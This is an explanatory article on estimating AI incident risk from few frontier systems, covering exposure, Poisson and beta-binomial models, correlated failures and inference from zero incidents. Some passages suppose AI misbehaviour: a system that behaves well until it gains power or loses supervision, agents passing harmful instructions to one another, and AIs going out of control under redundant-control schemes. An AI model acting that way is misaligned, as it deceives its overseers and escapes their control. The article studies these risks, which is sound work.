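# Estimating the Risk of AI Incidents from a Small Number of Frontier Systems

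## What is being estimated, and why there are so few cases

Estimating AI incident risk generally means forecasting how often, over some coming period, advanced AI systems will cause harm or act outside the limits that people have set for them. In safety engineering, the level of risk combines how severe the consequences would be with how likely they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply that definition to the most capable AI models. They find little or no historical data for estimating the likelihood of the rare and severe events that people most want to know about.

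A frontier system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. Only a handful exist at any moment, each usually comes from one training process, and serious incidents are rare. Nobody estimating the risk from these systems has data like a car insurer's, which covers millions of cars that are much like next year's.

### Training runs, releases and deployments

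A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a huge set of numbers called parameters. Training starts with random values and adjusts them step by step using a large body of data. A training run is one complete execution of this process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run, which produces the named model, as the last step of a long search. Before that run, the company experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases.

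A release is the developer's decision to let others use the finished model, whether the public or a few chosen customers. Deployment means putting the model to work in a particular setting. One release leads to many deployments, and a developer can also deploy a model inside its own company without releasing it. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect in January 2027, also covers internal deployment. Large developers must regularly submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

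Final training runs are expensive. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and it expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same group's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. This growth is somewhat slower than 2.4-fold a year, though both figures are estimates with wide margins of error.

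However, cost can't be the whole reason developers train each model only once. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of released models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million by the end of 2025.

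A developer could probably afford to train a second copy of a frontier model, but would consider it a poor use of chips, because the copy would be about as good as the first and the same chips could go towards a better model. The repeated runs that would be most useful to a statistician therefore hardly exist at the frontier.

### How many frontier models there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how "frontier" is defined, but it is small under any strict definition. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity for five of the top frontier developers, but does not present them as a complete list: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) says the United States has three frontier champions and China has a changing group of dozens of strong companies.

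Looser definitions of a frontier system give larger numbers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford's yearly AI Index, counts 59 "notable" models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, but a notable model can be far from the frontier. The New York law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. More models exceed a fixed threshold like this every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI projected that the number of such models would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. Most of those would be ordinary by 2030 standards, so they would not amount to 200 cases of a frontier system.

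Counting product names can also overstate the number of distinct frontier systems. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, lists 44 major models that four companies released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The list mixes flagships with light models for everyday work, and some entries share a training run. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are the same underlying model, as TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) explains. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a verification programme or buy a particular enterprise product can use it.

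Outsiders can't work out how many separate training runs the 44 names represent. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems.

### What counts as one case

Fable and Mythos make two products and one model, and which number is right depends on the question. One can count at five levels.

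| Level | One unit | Rough number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | A company that trains frontier models | A handful |
| Model | The finished product of one training run | At most a few dozen a year, far fewer at the frontier |
| Configuration | A model with a given set of tools, instructions and safeguards | Many per model |
| Run | One session in which a finished model works on a task | Millions and up |
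| Action | One step within a run, such as a command or a message | Many per run |

The numbers rise sharply towards the bottom of the table, but they don't necessarily provide plenty of data for estimating risk, even though OpenAI alone serves around a billion users.

There is plenty of data about OpenAI's current models. Suppose a tester runs one model a million times on a wide range of tasks and records 20 incidents. If the runs are independent, the tester can estimate the model's incident rate under those conditions to within a factor of about two. The runs provide much less information about frontier models in general, or about the model the same company will train next year, because they all used the same parameters, produced by one set of data, one random start and one set of engineering decisions. If training gave the model a harmful tendency, it was present in every run, and if training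 happened to go well, the runs don't show how it could have gone badly. The million runs therefore count as only one observation of frontier models in general. Another million runs of the same model would make the estimate of its own incident rate more precise, but would not improve the estimate for frontier models in general.

Even a count of models can overstate the number of independent cases, because developers learn from each other. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to use as training data.

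### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits. Incidents can range from disasters to an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions on its own) deleting a file without permission. Laws tend to address the most severe events. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The rate of minor incidents is a poor guide to the rate of catastrophic ones, and vice versa, so a rate is of little use without its definition of "incident". The definition also has to settle what counts as a single event, such as whether a break-in involving three hundred copies of one model is one incident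 or three hundred.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, and the rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. One can measure exposure in runs, model-months or releases, and the choice affects the forecast. Suppose six models did 30 million runs between them in a year, with three incidents. The rate is then one incident per 24 model-months, or one per ten million runs. If the same six models do three times as many runs next year, the first rate predicts three incidents again and the second predicts nine. We can't tell from these data which is right, because that depends on whether incidents come from use or from some property of each model that shows up only once.

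Outsiders seldom see the number of runs, and the proxies for it differ. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its spending on serving customers grew 2.3-fold. An estimate of exposure based on revenue would therefore show six times the growth of one based on serving costs. Neither measure covers the company's internal use.

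A rate is also different from a probability. A probability applies to a stated outcome, such as "at least one incident next year", and lies between 0 and 1. A rate can be any positive number and has a unit, such as incidents per model-year.

### Chance and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives an example of why one number may not be enough. You are about to roll a six-sided die and have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely are you to roll a star?

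One of the three visible faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer. But only one of the six faces certainly has a star, and up to four might, so the probability could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls these two bounds belief and plausibility. The answers differ because the die involves two kinds of uncertainty. Risk analysts call the chance in the roll itself aleatory uncertainty. The hidden faces are already fixed, and not knowing what is on them is epistemic uncertainty.

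More data reduces the ignorance but not the randomness. If you rolled this die a million times, you would know almost exactly how often the star comes up, and so how many faces carry one, but the next roll would be as random as before. If someone then handed you a different die from the same workshop, again with three faces covered, you would be nearly back where you began. Each new frontier model is like a new die. Its developer can run it as often as it likes under test conditions before release, but data from last year's model helps only to the extent that the two models are alike.

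Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in AI risk and will for some time. One of his examples is a study in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That figure is precise for those models in those simulations, but it doesn't establish how a real crisis would develop or how far people would defer to the AI. His claim seems right for catastrophes but is probably too strong for minor, frequent incidents involving a widely used model. Those incidents are numerous enough for ordinary statistics, and Lohn himself treats common cyber intrusions that way.

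### One figure or a distribution

Suppose analysts expect 0.5 incidents of some serious kind in the coming year from all frontier systems together. A deterministic model, which returns one figure for given inputs, would return 0.5. This figure is an average over many imaginary years, because the number of incidents in any one year must be a whole number.

A stochastic model returns a probability for each possible outcome. The simplest one for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. To see where it comes from, cut the year into 365 days and give each day the same small chance of an incident, 0.5/365, whatever happened on the other days. The chance that all 365 days pass quietly is (1 − 0.5/365)³⁶⁵, or about 61%. Cut the year into ever shorter slots and the result settles on a formula:

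P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Here k is the number of incidents, λ (lambda) is the expected number, e is the constant 2.718…, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). For λ = 0.5:

| Incidents in the year | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61% |
| One | 30% |
| Two or more | 9% |

The two models give the same average but can leave people with quite different impressions of the risk. Someone told only to expect 0.5 incidents a year may not realise that the most likely result is a year with no incident, and so may take a quiet year as proof that the systems are safe. They may also not realise that about one year in eleven would bring two or more incidents. The difference between the models matters less when the expected count is large. If 10,000 minor incidents are expected, a Poisson model puts the result within about 2% of that figure 95% of the time, so the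 average is enough.

The Poisson formula assumes that the rate stays the same all year and that one incident does not make another more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, where a single flaw can affect every copy of a model at once. If each year has a 1-in-20 chance of a flaw that causes ten incidents, and there are no incidents otherwise, the expected number is again 0.5, but 95% of years have no incidents and 5% have ten. A stochastic model can therefore also be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong probability distribution.

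The estimate of λ may also be wrong. The percentages in the table describe only aleatory uncertainty because they treat the expected 0.5 incidents as known. If the true expectation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5, the probability of a year without incidents could be anywhere from 95% to under 1%. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Three percentages can do this as easily as a single average.

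### Three meanings of "deterministic"

The word is confusing because people in neighbouring fields use it differently. In the sense above, it refers to a calculation that returns a single figure, often an average.

Safety engineers also use deterministic requirements, which are rules that must hold in specified cases, however improbable those cases are. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the safety goal "No single failure shall cause loss of life". A design meets this goal only if it can withstand any single failure without loss of life, even a very unlikely failure.

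The third use concerns language models themselves. A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, favoring likelier pieces, so the same question can get different answers. Some systems let the user turn this randomness off, so that the model always picks the likeliest piece and, in principle, the same input always gets the same output. People call such a model deterministic, but its risk is still a matter of chance, because users will send it millions of different inputs and nobody knows in advance which of them will lead to an incident. The number of incidents in a year therefore stays as uncertain as the inputs are.

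## Probability theory: how chance works when there are few systems

A forecaster with ten frontier systems can't ignore luck the way an insurer with a million customers largely can. The insurer's accident-free years offset crashes, so the total comes out close to the average. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which treats tumours as populations of cells, compares each cell's fate to a coin flip. With many flips, heads and tails come out nearly equal and the population grows at close to its expected rate, but the split can be very uneven when there are only a few.

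Suppose that n systems each have a probability p of being dangerous, and that one system's luck has nothing to do with another's. The expected number of dangerous systems is np. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results fall from the average, is √(np(1 − p)). The average grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n, because some systems' good luck cancels others' bad luck. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

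√(np(1 − p)) / np = √((1 − p) / np)

With a hundred times as many systems, the relative spread is a tenth as large. For p = 10%:

| Systems | Expected number dangerous | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 95 | 0.95% |

If each system independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the number of dangerous systems among 100,000 will almost always be within 3% of the expected 10,000. Among ten systems, the expected number is one, but exactly one will be dangerous only 39% of the time.

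### Individual luck and shared shocks

Population biologists have the same problem with rare species, and they distinguish two kinds of chance. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* describes demographic stochasticity as independent coin flips that determine whether each individual survives, grows or reproduces. Environmental stochasticity is variation in conditions such as temperature or rainfall, which changes the odds for the whole population at once.

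If 10,000 birds each have an 80% chance of surviving the winter and only individual luck matters, about 8,000 survive, give or take 40. But a severe winter might cut every bird's chance to 50% and kill about 3,000 more. *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities* explains that demographic noise, which comes from individual luck, grows with the square root of the population, while environmental noise, which comes from shared shocks, grows in proportion to the population itself. In a larger population, the variation from individual luck is therefore a smaller share of the total, but a severe winter would still kill the same share of the birds.

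People can easily mistake a shared cause for individual luck. In 1977 the last 18 kākāpō (large flightless parrots) in Fiordland, New Zealand, were all male. If each bird's sex were an independent coin flip, the chance of all 18 being the same sex would be about 1 in 131,000. A more likely explanation is that predators killed more females than males.

In AI, individual luck corresponds to chance in a single run, or in a single training run if we are comparing models. A shared shock might be a flaw in data that several developers use, or a new kind of attack that works against many models. The same mathematics applies directly, but the comparison with biology is weaker. Copies of a model are identical, unlike birds of one species. Ecologists can record how much conditions vary because mild winters follow hard ones, but a flaw in a model stays until someone fixes it, and nobody has decades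 of data on comparable frontier models. Developers may also patch every copy after an incident to prevent another, whereas hard winters don't prevent later ones.

### Ten systems, one of them dangerous on average

If ten frontier systems each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous systems is one. If the chances are also independent, the probability that none of the systems is dangerous is about 35%.

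If the ten draws are independent, each system is safe with probability 0.9, and all ten are safe with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose all ten developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that this method makes systems dangerous. Either all ten systems are dangerous or none is, so the probability that none is dangerous is 90%.

The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. It gives the ten systems a common probability of being dangerous, Q, and treats Q itself as uncertain. Perhaps the methods of the day are good and Q is near 0, or perhaps they are bad and Q is near 1. Once Q is fixed, each system gets its own independent draw. Q follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. We need two facts about it:

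average of Q = α / (α + β)

correlation between any two systems: ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

A correlation of 0 means the draws are independent, and a correlation of 1 means all the systems have the same outcome. For an average of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, α + β must equal 1, so α = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

Take the systems one at a time. The first is safe with probability β / (α + β), which is 0.9. If it turns out safe, Q is probably low, and the chance that the second is safe rises to (β + 1) / (α + β + 1) = 1.9/2, or 95%. After two safe systems, the third has a 2.9/3 chance, and so on up to 9.9/10 for the tenth. The probability that all ten are safe is the product:

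0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × … × 9.9/10 ≈ 0.74

| Dangerous systems | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | One shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 74% | 90% |
| Exactly one | 39% | 7% | 0% |
| Two or more | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| All ten (included in the row above) | 1 in 10 billion | 1.3% | 10% |

A deterministic model would return 1 in every column.

Correlation lowers the risk when a single dangerous system is enough for a disaster, because it makes it more likely that there are none. It raises the risk when people rely on several protections to back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 10%, with a disaster only if all ten fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and nine of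 the ten safeguards add nothing. The beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.3%, which is about one-eighth of the probability under perfect correlation but 130 million times the probability under independence.

Some proposals for controlling AI depend on the systems being independent. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* considers creating many AIs so that the others can shut down any that gets out of control. It draws each AI's capability independently and assumes an average 5% chance of an AI going out of control. If the AIs have fairly similar capabilities, the calculated probability of catastrophe is at most 15% with ten AIs and at most 1% with 200, both with 95% confidence. The essay leaves open what happens if the draws are not independent. If a shared flaw made all 200 AIs go out of control at once, none would be left to intervene, and a catastrophe would be at least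 as likely as the flaw.

The correlation between systems does not by itself determine the probability that none is dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the ten systems are either all dangerous or all safe, and a 50% chance that their draws are independent. The correlation between any two systems is again 0.5. The probability that none is dangerous is 90% in the first case and 35% in the second, which averages to 62%, compared with 74% under the beta-binomial.

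Differences between the systems matter less here. In ecology, *Population variability across geographical ranges* lists differences between individuals in their odds of birth and death as one driver of demographic stochasticity. If five of our systems each had a 19% chance of being dangerous and the other five each had a 1% chance, with independent draws, the probability that none is dangerous would be 33% instead of 35%.

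### Does risk compound over time?

The same issue arises for one system running over many months. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, used to argue that if running some AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has about a 95% chance. The world has to survive all 60 months, so the total risk is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

He later noticed that this works only if each month's risk is independent of the others. The 5% might instead reflect uncertainty about a fixed fact. Suppose we think it 95% likely that the system is completely safe, and 5% likely that it would destroy the world on its first day. The risk is then 5% over both a month and five years, because surviving the first day would show that the system is safe.

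Krueger first described this as a difference between aleatory uncertainty, which compounds, and epistemic uncertainty, which doesn't. People who replied pointed out that compounding depends on whether the months are independent, and he agreed. Aleatory uncertainty doesn't always compound. If training randomly gives a system good or bad values once, running it for longer or running more copies doesn't repeat the draw. Epistemic uncertainty can compound even when nothing about the system is random. Suppose a fixed but unknown 1% of all possible questions lead the system to a dangerous answer. Each unrelated question is in effect a new draw, so after 100 of them the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

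Other cases fall in between. One reply compared AI to ordinary software, where most of the risk comes when engineers first switch something on. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, which would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster each month, and is otherwise safe. The first month's risk is again 5%, but the five-year risk is 10%. A risk of "5% a month" can therefore mean a five-year risk of 5%, 10% or 95%.

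In this last example, a flawed system would have only a one in eight chance of staying quiet for three months, so three quiet months lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 1.4%. This assumes that a flawed system would act on its flaw right away. A system that behaves well until conditions change, perhaps until it has more power or less supervision, would be just as quiet as a safe one, and the probability of a flaw would stay at 10% no matter how long it stayed quiet.

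Krueger raised this difficulty himself, though he still counted survival as some evidence of safety. Dung and Mai consider it among other failure modes. A system might learn to behave well in training and then change its behaviour rapidly in situations that training did not include. How much we can learn from a month without incidents depends on how likely a dangerous system would have been to cause one in that time.

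### When one case leads to another

Some incidents cause further incidents. A compromised AI agent could pass harmful instructions to other agents, which could pass them on. Mathematicians model such chains as branching processes, in which each case produces a random number of new cases, each of which does the same.

Suppose the number of successors to each case follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5. A deterministic model multiplies the number of cases by 1.5 in each generation, so one case becomes 1.5, then 2.25, and about 58 by the tenth generation. But there is a 22% probability, e^(−1.5), that the first case has no successors and the chain ends.

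Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case eventually dies out. If the first case has k successors, each starts a chain of its own, and all k chains die out with probability qᵏ. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

q = e^(1.5(q − 1))

This equation has two solutions, 1 and about 0.417. When the mean is above 1, the smaller solution is the probability that a chain dies out, so about 42% of chains do. The deterministic figure of 58 cases is an average over all chains, including those that have already ended. The chains still going average about 99 cases in that generation.

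Tremblay (2026) makes the same point about species in *Stochastic extinction*. A population that grows on average can still die out through bad luck, and small populations are much more likely to. A forecast of growth is more reliable when there are more starting cases. If five cases start separate chains, each with a 0.417 probability of dying out, the probability that all five die out is 0.417⁵, or about 1.3%.

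This again assumes that the chains are independent. Suppose instead that a safeguard shared by all the agents has a 50% chance of blocking every transmission, and that otherwise each case leads to three more on average. The overall mean is still 1.5, but the chance that every chain dies out is at least 50%, whether there are five starting cases or five hundred.

### How alike are frontier models?

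The size of the correlation therefore matters a great deal, and people disagree about how large it is for frontier models. There are economic reasons to expect them to be similar. Training a model costs far more than running a copy, so most organisations use a model that someone else trained. The few that train their own have good reason to imitate methods that already work, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers also use current models to help build new ones, which could pass on flaws.

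Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still make everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because decision-makers who share the rule make the same errors. The related component-sharing hypothesis is that models built from the same components, such as training data, tend to fail together.

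There is evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across different companies. In the first dataset, having the same developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and a typical difference in one model's accuracy with about 5. If that pattern holds at the frontier, the number of companies is a poor estimate of the number of independent cases.

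But some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, even unrelated models will tend to choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for this with 38 models and ten sets of questions. They gave each pair of models a shared-error score, which is 0 when the two share wrong answers no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always fail together. They also measured how similar the models in each pair were by testing how well a compression program could shrink their outputs together. The most similar pairs had an average shared-error score of 0.17, compared with 0.09 for the least similar.

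These scores suggest that shared failure is real but modest, although they are probably too low for our purpose. Tieman and Markou used the other models' errors to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, so a flaw common to all 38 models would look like a tempting answer, and the correction would remove part of its effect from the scores.

The connection between models' errors seems much stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. However, it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question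 would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. The high correlations therefore partly reflect how hard the events were to predict.

None of these studies measured dangerous behaviour. Two models could miss the same chemistry question but have quite different tendencies to exceed their authority, or miss different questions but share that tendency. The main argument against a strong correlation is that developers share architectures and much of their data but differ in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. If dangerous tendencies depend on fine-tuning, one developer may prevent them while another fails to. A rival might also copy a model's abilities but do less safety work. The usual reply is that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to particular tasks and doesn't change its underlying aims.

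Fine-tuning methods may share weaknesses. Dung and Mai checked seven safety techniques against seven ways of failing and found that training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using weaker supervisors to train stronger models share almost all of these failure modes. Their analysis is exploratory, and shared weaknesses do not prove that the methods would fail at the same time. Still, differences in fine-tuning seem to offer less protection than the number of developers would suggest. Chance differences between training runs also matter, and only experiments can show how large they are.

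Assuming that frontier models are completely independent is hard to defend, and so is treating them all as one case. Nobody has measured the correlation for serious incidents, but even a weak one would change the risk considerably. In the ten-system example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability that none is dangerous from 35% to 48%, and the probability that all ten are dangerous from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 59,000.

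### When a deterministic model is good enough

A deterministic model is good enough when incidents are numerous and nearly independent. The relative standard deviation of a Poisson count is one over the square root of the expected number, so with 400 expected incidents it is 5%.

Large numbers are not enough if the cases are correlated. For n systems with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the count is

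√(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If a million systems each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of dangerous systems is 0.3% of the expected number. If each pair of systems has a correlation of 0.01, it is 30%, the same as for 100 independent systems, so the effective sample size is about 100. Adding more systems would barely reduce this percentage.

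The average is also enough when losses add up, so that ten incidents cause ten times the loss of one. In the ten-system example, the expected loss would then be the same in all three columns. It would differ if the first incident were irreversible, or if ten at once overwhelmed the people who had to respond.

Whether to treat something as a known cause or as chance also depends on who is modelling it. Tremblay's example is a drought, which is a known cause of decline to someone modelling one population but a random shock to someone modelling many populations without tracking the weather. Similarly, engineers who have found a flaw in a model can include it in their calculations as a fact, while someone forecasting next year's models has to treat the presence of a similar flaw as a matter of chance.

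## Statistical inference: what zero or a few incidents can show

Nobody knows the probability that a frontier system is dangerous, so people have to infer it from the record of incidents so far. For the most serious kinds of incident, that record is usually empty. An empty record is still informative, because if the incident rate were high enough, an incident would almost certainly have happened by now.

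### The rule of three

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same unknown probability p of an incident. The chance that all n pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent trials produce no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident probability p is the value above which such a record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/n for large n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It is less accurate for small n. With five trials it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

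After one incident, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of having had at most one is 5%.

| Independent trials | Limit after no incidents | Limit after one incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 4.7 in a million |

The first incident raises the upper limit on the rate by only about half, but it rules out a rate of zero. One incident in a million runs is consistent, at 90% confidence, with any rate from about 0.05 to 4.7 per million, a more than ninetyfold range.

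### How many cases are in a million runs?

Suppose five frontier models have each done 200,000 runs without a serious incident. Treating the million runs as independent trials gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 serious incidents per million runs, while treating the five models as the trials gives a limit of about 45% on the chance that a model has a serious incident in 200,000 runs.

Both can be right. The first puts an upper limit on these five models' incident rate per run under the same conditions, provided the runs are independent. The second puts an upper limit on the share of frontier models with a flaw serious enough to show up within 200,000 runs.

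For the average rate per run across frontier models in general, the amount of evidence lies somewhere in between, because runs of one model are correlated. Let m be the number of runs per model, n the total number of runs, and ρ the correlation between any two runs of the same model. As with correlated systems, the variance of the incident count (the square of its standard deviation) grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives

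effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200,000 runs per model and a correlation of 0.01, the denominator is about 2,000. The million runs then provide about as much information as 500 independent runs, and the upper limit rises to about 0.6%.

| Correlation between runs of one model | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |
| 0.001 | about 5,000 | 0.06% |
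| 0.01 | about 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | about 50 | 6% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

When m is large, the effective sample size approaches the number of models divided by ρ, which is 5/0.01 = 500. Adding five more models would double this limit, while running ten times as many runs on the same models would not change it.

The formula is an approximation. It assumes that every model does the same number of runs, that all pairs of runs within a model are equally correlated, and that the models are independent of each other. Independence is doubtful because different models often make the same mistakes. The formula also matches only the variance of the count, but the upper limit depends on the chance of seeing no incidents, which the correlation alone does not determine. If incident rates vary between models as in the beta-binomial model, the exact limit for a correlation of 0.01 is about 0.08%. If some models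 are flawed and the rest never cause an incident, the limit is about 0.8%, because the five models with no incidents could all lack the flaw. The 0.6% is therefore rough even if the correlation is 0.01, and that value is only an illustration.

### What people believed beforehand

An upper limit is not a best estimate, and it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies below it. To get either, we need a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what someone believed before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem then updates the prior to give a posterior.

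Beta distributions are convenient priors here. If the prior has parameters α and β, and k incidents occur in n independent trials, the estimated risk in the next trial is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

A uniform prior, with α = β = 1, treats every value of p as equally likely. Jeffreys' prior, with α = β = 0.5, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. People use both as neutral starting points, but they give different estimates.

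| Evidence | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No incidents in 5 models | 14% | 8% |
| One incident in 5 models | 29% | 25% |
| No incidents in 10 models | 8% | 5% |
| No incidents in a million independent runs | 1 in a million | 0.5 in a million |

The choice of prior usually matters less as data accumulate, but with no incidents the first estimate stays about twice the second, however long the record gets. A single incident would reduce that ratio more than a million incident-free runs would.

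Both priors also start from an average risk of 50%, which few people would believe of frontier models. Starting from a more plausible average doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two people begin with an average risk of 10%, one with α = 1 and β = 9, the other with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. After five clean models, the first estimates the risk at 6.7% and the second at 1.7%. The second person began thinking that either nearly all models were safe or nearly all were dangerous, so the first few clean models lowered their estimate much more.

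Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used the uniform prior to estimate how far to trust a development method that has always worked. After n successes in n products, the expected chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five. They considered even this figure optimistic because it assumes the next product resembles the earlier ones. Engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

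### Proving very low rates by testing

The most demanding safety requirements are far stricter than any incident-free record of realistic length can establish. Littlewood and Strigini's main example was the requirement that certain critical equipment in civil aircraft fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

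Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, its failure rate is constant, and we had no useful knowledge of that rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the chance of surviving another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving as long again as it already has. To be even 50% confident of a billion failure-free hours, we would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, after one year without a serious AI incident, the chance of going one more year without one would be 50%, and the chance of going five more years would be 17%.

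Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The remaining ones are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

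Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that classical statistics would require an impractically large amount of testing for life-critical software, and that models of how reliability grows during debugging do not remove the need for it.

Cars face less extreme requirements, but the amount of testing is still enormous. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports their main figures. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a fatality. This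 follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile. Showing that they are 20% safer, while allowing for the fatalities that would occur along the way, would take about 5 billion miles. As of 2020, Waymo, a leading developer of driverless cars, had driven more than 20 million miles.

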